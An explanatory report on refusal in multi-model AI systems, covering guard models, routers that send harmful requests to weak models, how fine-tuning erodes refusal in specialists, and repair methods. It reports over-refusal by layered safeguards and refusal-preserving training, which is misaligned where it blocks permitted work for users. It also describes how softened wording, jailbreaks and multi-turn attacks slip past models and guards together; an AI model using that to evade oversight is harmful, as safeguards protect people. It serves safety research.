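# Where refusal happens in AI systems that combine aligned and unaligned specialist models

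## Refusal as a property of a whole system

Some AI systems divide the work of answering a request among several language models. One may be a general chat model and the others specialists trained mainly for one domain, such as maths, code, medicine or finance. General chat models usually refuse to help with crimes, weapons or abuse, but many specialists rarely refuse. Whether the system refuses a harmful request therefore depends on which components the request passes through and what each does with it.

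Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that encrypts every file in a folder with a password, to protect a backup. The assistant passes the request to a code specialist, which writes the program. Another user wants nearly the same program to run on a hospital's computers, with a note demanding payment. A capable code specialist can write both, and its developers may never have trained it to treat them differently. If they haven't, a refusal has to come from another part of the system, such as a filter in front of the specialist, the model that picked the specialist, or a check on the finished code.

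Harmlessness training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. With respect to refusal, a model is aligned if it has had effective harmlessness training and unaligned otherwise. An unaligned model need not have bad aims. For example, a maths model that works through any problem it receives, including one about explosives, is unaligned.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text from a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it does what a user asks. In harmlessness training, which comes after instruction tuning or alongside it, developers train the model on examples of refusals of harmful requests, or have people or other models rank its responses and adjust it towards the preferred ones. According to *HarmBench*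 (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), such training often gives a model a "refusal mechanism", by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

Instruction tuning alone does not teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested an instruction-tuned model from Mistral and found that it complied with even their most unsafe prompts. After they shared the result, Mistral added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated. They also cite OpenAI's account that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully to unsafe requests until further training taught it to refuse.

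Pre-training leaves a weak tendency to refuse. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model or system declines, for three base models. It was 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. The paper traced the refusals to less than 1% of each network, and switching that part off stopped them. The online post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports refusal rates of 48% for base models and 90% for chat models, with both declining 3% of harmless requests. Its tests on two model families suggest that chat training mostly reinforces a mechanism already in place. The base models' refusal rates are too low to be a reliable safeguard, but they explain why a specialist never trained to refuse will still sometimes do so.

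Some specialists are unaligned because they never had harmlessness training, and others because they lost its effects during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a specialist. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe the maths model DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct as accepting questions in chat form without ever having been trained to refuse any. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that fine-tuning weakens refusal even when the domain data contain nothing harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, a model had a refusal rate of 62–67% after ordinary training on medical exam questions.

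The loss of refusal can be partial and hard to see. One medical version of an aligned Llama-2 model tested by Chhabra and colleagues still answered none of 100 harmful requests put to it plainly, but an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time. It is also not always clear from outside whether a specialist lost its safety training or never had any. Chawla and colleagues list the maths model among specialists whose fine-tuning eroded their safety, but elsewhere in the same paper they list it as one that never had safety training. The difference matters for repair because Chhabra and colleagues restore refusal by copying an internal pattern associated with it from the aligned ancestor into the specialist's weights, which is not possible for a specialist with no aligned ancestor.

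### Where a system can refuse

A request can meet a refusal at five places on its way through a system.

1. A check on the incoming request. Usually a guard model does this, a separate classifier that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, though a list of fixed rules can do it too.
2. The router or the orchestrator. A router reads the request and picks one model to answer it. An orchestrator is a model that plans the task, calls other models as tools and uses what they return.
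3. The specialist, if it has any harmlessness training left.
4. A check on the answer before it goes any further, again usually by a guard model.
5. The model that writes the final reply. Often this is the orchestrator, which can decline to pass on what a specialist has produced.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) defines a router as a function that assigns each request to one of N models to get the best trade-off between quality and cost. The router has no option to decline a request, and its objective doesn't include harm. A router of this kind can add to refusal only by sending harmful requests to a model that refuses, and several of the routers tested in the paper mostly did the opposite.

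In some designs the models are too closely joined for the five places to be separate. A mixture of experts is one network containing several parallel sub-networks ("experts") and an internal router that weights them for each token (a piece of text). Other designs combine the probabilities that separate models assign to each possible next token. A small aligned model can then act as a safety anchor by shifting an unaligned model's probabilities towards a refusal. After a refusal, some products use a fallback, which sends the blocked request to another model instead of ending the exchange.

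The software around a model can change how often requests are refused. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested the same model on 1,120 safety questions with and without an external risk control system, which flags requests and declines them automatically (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and declined 5.6%. With the control system, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and refusals rose to 27.3%. When the testers added jailbreaks, wording designed to get round refusal, the rate of unsafe answers was 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it. Anyone can download the model, but the control system does not come with it, so a refusal rate measured on DeepSeek's own service does not show how often the model would refuse in someone else's.

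### Counting the harmful requests that get through

The basic accounting is short. Let s₁ be the share of harmful requests that goes to model 1 and a₁ the share of those that model 1 answers, with s₂ and a₂ for model 2 and so on. Let m be the share that the filters miss. Then

share of harmful requests answered = m × (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …)

In an example with invented numbers, a system receives 1,000 harmful requests. Its router sends 600 to an aligned chat model, which answers 5% of them, and 400 to a code specialist, which answers 80%. The chat model therefore gives 30 answers and the specialist gives 320, for a total of 350. A guard model catches 80% of harmful requests, so m is 0.2 and 70 of the 350 get through.

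The specialist gives nearly all of the harmful answers. If the developers retrain the chat model until it answers no harmful requests, the total drops only from 350 to 320. If they instead change the router so that it sends the specialist 200 harmful requests rather than 400, the total drops from 350 to 200 without changing either model.

Each factor has to describe the requests that reach that stage. The specialist's a is its answer rate on the harmful requests that the router sends it, which may differ in kind from those in a general test. Similarly, m is the share that the guard misses among requests the models would answer. Developers usually have only the guard's miss rate over a whole test set, which includes requests the models would have declined anyway.

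### When the layers miss the same requests

Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces its appeal to fields such as nuclear safety, where one measure is meant to hold when another fails. The share of attacks that gets past every layer is the product of the shares each layer misses, but only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

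Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that examine the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The plain product is the special case in which ρ is zero.

There is good evidence that ρ is well above zero for a chat model and the guard in front of it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, keeping the intent the same. The target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an aligned open model from Google, and a request counted as answered if the model complied in any of eight attempts. In the middle wording, which states the aim plainly, the model answered 71 requests. The guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all 647, so if its misses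 were independent of the model's, it would have missed about 16 of the 71. It flagged only 35% of them and missed about 46.

These figures imply a correlation of about 0.35. With the same correlation, the invented system above, where the models answer 35% and the guard misses 20%, would let through nearly 14% of harmful requests instead of 7%.

Karne's explanation is that the model and the guards both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. When the wording is softened, the model answers more requests (340 in the indirect version, 12 in the blunt one) and every guard flags fewer. Adding more guards of the same sort did not help much. At the same false-alarm rate, no pair in which either guard could raise the flag beat the best single guard. These guards judged only requests. A check on the answer reads different text, so its failures may overlap less with the model's.

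When layers work in different ways, their combined miss rate can be close to the product of their individual miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent. When Yang paired one judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, both missed 1.3%, about what multiplication predicts. However, no attacker was adapting to the rules in this test, and the rules missed more than half of the actions in another set from outside their target domain.

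The reason two layers fail together is less settled. They may share a mechanism, or some requests may be hard for any detector. Yang could attribute 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. In either case, multiplying the layers' failure rates underestimates how often both fail. A developer can fix a shared mechanism by choosing a different kind of layer, but this helps less if the requests themselves are hard.

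Because any single layer can block a request, harmful or harmless, each added check also tends to raise over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a seven-layer stack that declined 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% implied by measurements of the separate layers.

### What the tests measure

Many of the published figures come from four sets of test requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench. *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (2025) describes AdvBench as 520 harmful instructions on themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and a classifier that detects whether an answer carries out the behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer.

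XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and adds 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that comply with everything. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 safe prompts, including about 1,000 that models are especially likely to refuse, and 600 toxic ones. Across 32 models, it found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, so a high refusal rate on AdvBench alone may come from a model that over-refuses in general.

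The harmful sets also have a bias that matters for the overlap between layers. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), AdvBench and HarmBench use words with obviously bad connotations more than real wrongdoers would. Given Karne's results, this blunt wording should make both models and guards look better than they are.

The simpler way to score a response is to search it for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count a refusal if one appears. The alternative is to have a classifier, a language model or a person judge whether the response is harmful. The results differ because a response can contain no refusal phrase and still be useless to a wrongdoer, and because some models apologise and then give the harmful answer. A model can also respond safely without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training models to do this by judging the safety of the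 output instead of making a yes-or-no decision about the request.

Automated evaluators also disagree with each other. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) had eight of them score the same responses from two Llama models to the 520 AdvBench requests under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%, but one evaluator's scores made the older model look clearly more vulnerable, and another's made the newer one look so. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as a moderation tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

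Phrase-matching detects refusals well enough in mainstream chat models, whose refusals follow a formula. Cui and colleagues found that it came within 2.4% of a language model's verdicts for a version of GPT-3.5 and within 1.2% for Llama-3-70b. It is less reliable as a measure of harmlessness in unaligned models. When Chawla and colleagues tested the base model Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench and AdvBench requests, 16.9% of its responses contained refusal phrases, but a classifier judged 51.7% not harmful, largely because the model often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Counting the 83% of responses without refusal phrases as answers in the accounting above would overstate the model's harmful answers by about 35 percentage points.

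## A maths specialist that rarely refuses

On its own, the maths model DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct refuses about one in nine harmful requests. Chawla and colleagues measured this while testing AlignBeam, a method in which a small aligned model influences the first words of a specialist's answer. They report each model's refusal rate with AlignBeam and the gain over the unmodified model, so the unmodified rate is the difference between the two. With AlignBeam, the maths model refused 80.6% of AdvBench requests, a gain of 69.4 points, so it refused 11.2% without it. On the standard HarmBench requests, it refused 63.5% with AlignBeam, a gain of 50.9 points, and so 12.6% without it.

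The paper's appendix lists the same two baselines. In a passage on HarmBench, the main text gives a different gain for the maths model, 64.9 points, but this is the gain on the two sets combined, from 11.5% to 76.4%. The same subtraction gives higher refusal rates for a medical and a finance specialist, both derived from Llama 3. The table below adds Llama-3.1-8B, a base model used as a reference.

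| Unmodified model | Refused, AdvBench | Refused, HarmBench | Refused, both sets | Judged harmless, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 12.6% | 11.5% | 45.7% |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2% | 16.8% | 34.5% | 53.4% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% | 23.4% | 28.1% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 17.5% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 51.7% |

A response counted as a refusal if it contained one of 22 stock phrases. Some of these are single words such as "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that uses one to warn the user and then helps also counts. The last column comes from the HarmBench classifier, and the models rank differently on the two measures. The medical specialist refused more often than the finance specialist, but it also gave harmful answers to more requests (47% compared with 25%).

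The classifier judged that the maths model gave harmful answers to 54% of requests, well below the roughly 88% that its low refusal rate would suggest. A different classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated only 14% of the model's responses safe on 100 harmful requests from another set, JailbreakBench. This specialist's answer rate, as used in the previous section, could therefore be anywhere from about 54% to 86%, depending on the classifier and the requests.

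A safety instruction did not make up for an unaligned model's missing training. When Chawla and colleagues gave one to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's refusal rate on the two sets fell slightly, from 16.9% to 14.3%.

Other specialists refuse far more. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) reports that MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, refused 99% of 466 unsafe medical queries. Mathstral-7B, a maths model from Mistral, scored 92% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, so the score is not a refusal rate. It allows about 36 mistakes, and even if all of them were on unsafe prompts, Mathstral handled about 82% of those safely. A model's domain is therefore a poor guide to whether it refuses.

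### What code specialists refuse

For code specialists, the refusal rate depends heavily on whether a test asks for an explanation or for code. A user can ask how a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes) works, or ask the model to write one. Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 public sets of malicious-code requests in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* and cited their own unpublished test of 13 code specialists. These models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

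This is the wrong way round for safety, since an explanation leaves the user with work to do and a finished program may run as it stands. It also makes general test sets misleading for these models. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody had five language models sort 6,675 requests from eight sets by majority vote. The models labelled 4,748 as requests for working code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. Four of the sets consist almost entirely of requests for code, but Young and Moody had earlier found only 129 such requests among the 520 in AdvBench. A code specialist could therefore do well on AdvBench and still write malware on request.

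Three of the sets in the review give an idea of the level of refusal:

- RMCBench (2024) put 473 requests to 11 models, which refused 28.7% of them. They refused 40.4% when the request was in words and 11.5% when it came with code to work from.
- MalwareBench (2025) put 320 handwritten requests to 29 models, among them Qwen-Coder, StarCoder and CodeLlama. On average the models refused 60.9%, and 39.9% once the testers added jailbreaks.
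- MOCHA (2025) tested 20 models, including five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, two of DeepSeek-Coder, and Mistral's Codestral. Average refusal rates ran from 2.5% to 49.0% for open models and from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed ones. When the testers spread a malicious task over several turns, refusal fell by as much as 54.1 points, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

These averages are weak evidence about newer specialists because they mix general models with code specialists from early 2025 or before. The figures are also hard to compare because none of the 13 sets came with a standard measure of how far independent raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. Results also depend on the setting. In JAWS-Bench, another set in the review, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked inside a coding agent as when it answered a plain prompt.

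Some "safety" scores for code models measure how often a model writes insecure code, not how often it refuses. Gan and colleagues report that 18% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's outputs contained insecure code, such as code open to a known type of attack, and treat this as the most severe loss of safety among their three specialists. A model can write insecure code for an honest user and still refuse to write malware, or the reverse.

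### What fine-tuning does to an aligned model

A specialist model's low refusal rate does not show that specialist training caused it. Establishing that requires testing the same model before and after the training. Chawla and colleagues give no refusal rates for the models from which the maths, medical and finance specialists were trained, and their table classes the medical and finance specialists as base models.

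The best-known of these is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned two aligned chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

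| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets of instructions and answers, each with many thousands of examples. Training made one pass through each. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

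Later papers sometimes confuse the results for harmful and harmless data. Chawla and colleagues, for instance, cite the work as evidence that 100 benign examples can substantially reduce refusal, but those 100 examples were harmful. Harmless data also weakened refusal, but the effect was much smaller and the amounts of data were much larger. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where harmless fine-tuning did the most damage. Malware and fraud are close to what code and finance specialists do.

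Maths data seems particularly damaging. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned the base model Llama-2-7B with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on three harmless tasks: GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems; SST2, which involves labelling film reviews as positive or negative; and Python programming. The attack success rate, averaged over AdvBench and two similar sets, rose in every case, to 66.0% after GSM8K, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after SST2. The paper shows the starting rates only in a chart.

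The form of the answers may explain part of the difference. Training a model to reply with a single label does little to prepare it to answer a harmful request usefully, whereas training on GSM8K teaches a model to work step by step through whatever problem it receives.

A more thoroughly aligned model can lose much less of its safety when fine-tuned. Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned chat model, on wealth-management conversations. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmlessly fell from 99.8% to 99.6% on AdvBench and from 83.6% to 75.7% on Sorry-Bench, a set of 440 requests covering many kinds of harm. The paper's text also reports a drop of 3.6 points on HarmBench, but its tables give 95.2% both before and after. On WildJailbreak, a set of longer and more disguised requests, the share rose from 62.2% to 81.4%.

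The difference from the GSM8K result may come from the data, or from the strength of the original alignment, since Meta's safety training went far beyond 10,000 examples. Either way, it is hard to explain a refusal rate of 11% by ordinary domain training of a well-aligned model. The rate fits better with a model that had little or no harmlessness training in the first place.

### How refusal weakens

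Qi and colleagues suggest that the main cause may be catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the new data more probable, and nothing in that objective rewards refusing. If a weight matters for both refusals and the new task, training adjusts it to suit the new task, regardless of the effect on refusals. The researchers also mention a second possible cause, the tension between harmlessness and helpfulness. A dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer trains the model only towards helpfulness.

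An experiment by Alssum and colleagues suggests that a model can learn most of the maths without losing its refusals. They used a method called A-GEM, which stores examples of refusals and checks each training update against them. If an update would make the stored refusals less likely, the method removes the part that does so. After training on GSM8K with this correction, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model solved 22.6% of the maths problems, compared with 24.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals because nothing in the training process protects them.

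Refusal is also easy to disrupt because it depends heavily on how an answer begins. Gan and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues both draw on research in which harmlessness training mostly affected the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with "I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that opens with the first step of a solution will most likely go on to the second step. Maths training makes a model more likely to open with a solution step whatever the request, and a modest shift in those first probabilities can change the whole answer.

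Chawla and colleagues found support for this in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 92.7% of AdvBench requests when an aligned model influenced only its first three tokens. Extending the influence to 20 tokens raised the rate only to 97.3%. DeepSeek-Math fit the pattern less well. When the aligned model influenced its first six tokens, it often began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, apparently because its training had included no examples of what follows a refusal.

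A third line of evidence comes from inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a vector, a long list of numbers. If researchers average these vectors over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones, they get a candidate for the refusal direction:

r = (mean vector for harmful requests) − (mean vector for harmless requests)

Each layer and token position has one candidate. Researchers keep the one with the strongest causal effect, meaning that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful ones.

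Chhabra and colleagues compared this direction in Llama-2-7b-chat and a medical model derived from it, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. In the medical model, harmful and harmless requests lay closer together along the direction, making them harder to tell apart. The layer they studied also added about a quarter less to the refusal signal than the same layer in the original. Almost all of this loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker input, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights.

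In this model, then, fine-tuning left the layer's own contribution to refusal largely intact but reduced what reached it. That would explain why the medical model still refused every plainly worded harmful request but complied much more often under attack. The evidence comes from one model and one layer, though, and a specialist that has lost more of its tendency to refuse may have changed in other ways.

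### Keeping refusal while training a specialist

The simplest precaution is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples reduced the share of responses rated most harmful from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The share was 5.5% before fine-tuning, so the safety examples reversed less than half of the increase.

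Alssum and colleagues got better results with methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They treated refusal as the old task. One of the best methods, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores a few harmful requests together with the aligned model's output scores for every possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

task loss + λ × ‖f(x) − z‖²

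where x is a stored request, z the aligned model's scores and f(x) the scores of the model in training. The constant λ sets how much weight refusal gets. The scores contain more information than the text of a refusal, because they record how probable the aligned model found every alternative. For GSM8K the researchers stored 250 safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data.

The table compares DER and A-GEM with two methods that store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for refusal. MagMax leaves fine-tuning unchanged and then merges the weights of the aligned model and the specialist.

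| Method | Attack success after GSM8K | Maths problems solved | Attack success after programming | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Replaying actual refusals, or checking against them, worked better than protecting weights in general. With EWC, the model lost more than half of its programming skill and was still less safe than with DER.

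DER also kept attack success low when the researchers replaced some of the maths data with harmful examples. With 30% harmful data, attack success was 4.8%, compared with 84.8% under ordinary fine-tuning. A-GEM did less well, with 16.6% attack success at only 10% harmful data. This is probably because the harmful examples, unlike the maths problems, directly conflict with the stored refusals.

The main drawback of DER is over-refusal. In the tests with 10% harmful data, models trained with it declined between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a medical or security specialist, whose legitimate users often ask questions that sound dangerous, over-refusal could matter more than the two or three points of lost accuracy.

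All of these methods except MagMax work during specialisation, so they mainly help the developer who trains the specialist. Someone who downloads a finished specialist would have to repeat its training, using the original data and the aligned starting model. MagMax avoids retraining but still requires the aligned model's weights.

### Repairing a finished specialist

The method of Chhabra and colleagues, SPECTRA, works on a specialist that already exists and involves no training. It takes the refusal direction r from the aligned ancestor and changes selected weight matrices in the specialist. If W is such a matrix, the new one is

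W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π is a filter that keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the change. If the original output for some input was h, the new output is

h′ = h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh

β measures how much of the refusal direction the filtered output already contains. It should be large for harmful requests, which pushes the model towards refusing, and close to zero for harmless ones, so the model behaves as before. The change is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

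The researchers also tried the specialist's own refusal direction and found it much less useful. In the medical Llama-2 model, injecting the specialist's direction reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 25%, while injecting the ancestor's direction at the same layer reduced it to 4%. These tests changed the full matrices, without the filter. The ancestor's direction responded strongly to harmful requests and weakly to harmless ones when the model chose its first word, while the specialist's direction barely distinguished them.

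Results for the full method varied widely between models. A finance specialist built on Google's Gemma 2 improved the most. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 21% to 0% on plain AdvBench requests and from 72% to 7% on harmful requests about finance. The medical Llama-2 model's rate on harmful medical requests fell from 29% to 12%. A finance specialist built on Llama 2 improved much less. Its rate on harmful finance requests fell from 8.5% to 7.0%, and the automated attack still succeeded 47% of the time, down from 62%. The researchers had to tune the strength and the filter separately for each model, and they expect attackers who adapt to the method could get round it.

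The side effects were small. In a test with 1,000 harmless instructions, the rate of false refusals rose by 1.3 points for the Gemma finance specialist and by at most 0.3 points for the other four models. Five other methods of editing or steering models raised that rate by 7.5 to 94 points on average. Scores on medical, legal and financial benchmarks rose or fell by about three points at most. The Gemma finance specialist gained the most safety but also lost the most general ability, dropping five points on a reading-comprehension test.

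SPECTRA may do little for a specialist that never had harmlessness training. Such a specialist may have no aligned ancestor to copy from, and Gan and colleagues point out that users of specialised models often lack access to one even when it exists.

A second obstacle may be that the update can only amplify a refusal signal already present in the specialist, because β is proportional to that signal. In the medical Llama-2 model, about three-quarters of the signal at the layer in question had survived, which left plenty to amplify. There may be very little in a model that never learned to connect harmful requests with refusing. The signal is unlikely to be exactly zero, since base models refuse some requests too, but Chhabra and colleagues tested only descendants of aligned chat models.

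The continual-learning methods have a similar limitation, because they preserve the behaviour of the model they start from. If that model answers harmful requests, there are no refusals to preserve. Alssum and colleagues had to align their base model before they could use these methods to protect its alignment.

An unaligned specialist needs harmlessness training, which can work late in a model's development. Fine-tuning models on about 10,000 malicious-code prompts from MOCHA raised refusal by up to 36% on MOCHA's own tests and up to 32.4% on tests from elsewhere, with no loss on two standard programming benchmarks. For a maths specialist, the equivalent would be to teach refusal after the maths, without erasing the maths skill.

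## A router that chooses between a strong and a weak model

A developer who can't retrain an unaligned specialist can still limit which requests reach it. In many systems a router does this, but most routers are built to save money. The best-studied kind chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost per million tokens at $24.70 for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. At those prices, a router that can safely send half of the requests to Mixtral cuts the bill nearly in half.

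The weak models in this research are general chat models, not specialists, but the same safety problem arises whenever the weak model refuses less than the strong one.

### How a cost-saving router learns

To learn when the strong model is worth its price, a router needs comparisons of the two models' answers to the same requests. Ong and colleagues took about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Any given pair of models appeared in few of these comparisons, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They then added about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and Mixtral, with GPT-4 as the judge.

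Each training example consists of a request q and a label l, which records a win for the strong model, a win for the weak model or a tie. The answers themselves are left out. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

Σ log P_θ(l | q)

where the sum runs over all the examples. The trained router can then estimate the probability that the strong model would win on a new request. Its operator sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the router applies the rule

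strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, otherwise weak model

A higher α saves more money. Ong and colleagues built four versions of the predictor. One looks up votes on similar past requests. Another, matrix factorisation, learns a score for each combination of model and request and compares the two models' scores. The other two, the small text classifier BERT and the much larger Llama 3 8B, are language models fine-tuned to predict the winner.

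They measured success by how much of the quality gap between the two models a router recovers:

gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the matrix factorisation router recovered half of the gap while sending only 13% of the questions to GPT-4. Random routing needed 49%. The best router needed 34% on GSM8K and 35% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. None of the three sets tests whether a system refuses harmful requests.

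Whether a request is harmful can affect this kind of training only through the votes. Suppose the strong model declines a harmful request and the weak model answers it. A user who wanted the answer will probably vote for the weak model, while a user who was testing the models' safety may vote for the strong one. The router is trained only on which model won, not on why, so a refusal can count against the strong model just as a poor answer would.

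The routers also worked, without retraining, on pairs of models absent from their training data, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Ong and colleagues concluded that the routers had learned general features of requests that separate strong models from weak ones. This helps save money but is bad for refusal, because the routing decision doesn't depend on how the weak model in use behaves. If a developer replaced an aligned weak model with an unaligned one, the router would keep sending it the same harmful requests.

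### Where the routers sent harmful requests

Kassem and colleagues tested three of these routers on 50 plainly worded requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the strong model and the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers from Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, each of which chooses between two models from the same company.

| Router | Strong model | Weak model | Harmful requests sent to the strong model |
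|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 4% |
| BERT | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 48% |
| Random choice | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |

Of the 50 requests, 4% is two, but a chart in the same paper gives 2%, or one request, for the same test. The 69.3% can't be a share of 50, so it is either an error or comes from a different number of requests. These discrepancies are too small to change the main result. Random choice would send about 25 of the 50 to the strong model, so the matrix factorisation and BERT routers clearly favoured the weak model for harmful requests, and the router built on Llama 3 did no better than chance.

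Kassem and colleagues also measured how the two models responded. Mistral-7B answered every plain harmful request and GPT-4o answered none. With no filters in the system, the accounting from the first section gives, for the matrix factorisation router,

share of harmful requests answered = 0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 0% = 96%

The system would answer 48 of the 50 requests, even though one of its two models refuses all of them. It would answer about 25 with random routing and none if every request went to GPT-4o.

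The calculation assumes that each model behaves behind the router as it did in the researchers' own test, and that nothing else checks the request or the answer. The particular requests each model received don't affect the result, because the answer rates are 100% and 0%.

The models were already old when Kassem and colleagues presented the study at EACL, a conference on language processing, in March 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and this version of Mistral-7B in 2023. The Mistral model was also an extreme case. For any pair of models, the accounting can be rewritten as

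share answered = a_s + w × (a_w − a_s)

where a_s and a_w are the answer rates of the strong and weak models and w is the share of harmful requests that goes to the weak one. The router's choices matter only in proportion to the difference between the two models. The Anthropic router on Bedrock sent 90% of the harmful requests to the weaker model, but Kassem and colleagues did not measure how often either Claude model answered them. If Haiku answered 5% and Sonnet 2%, to take invented figures, the system would answer 4.7%. A system that pairs an aligned chat model with an unaligned specialist is closer to the GPT-4o and Mistral case.

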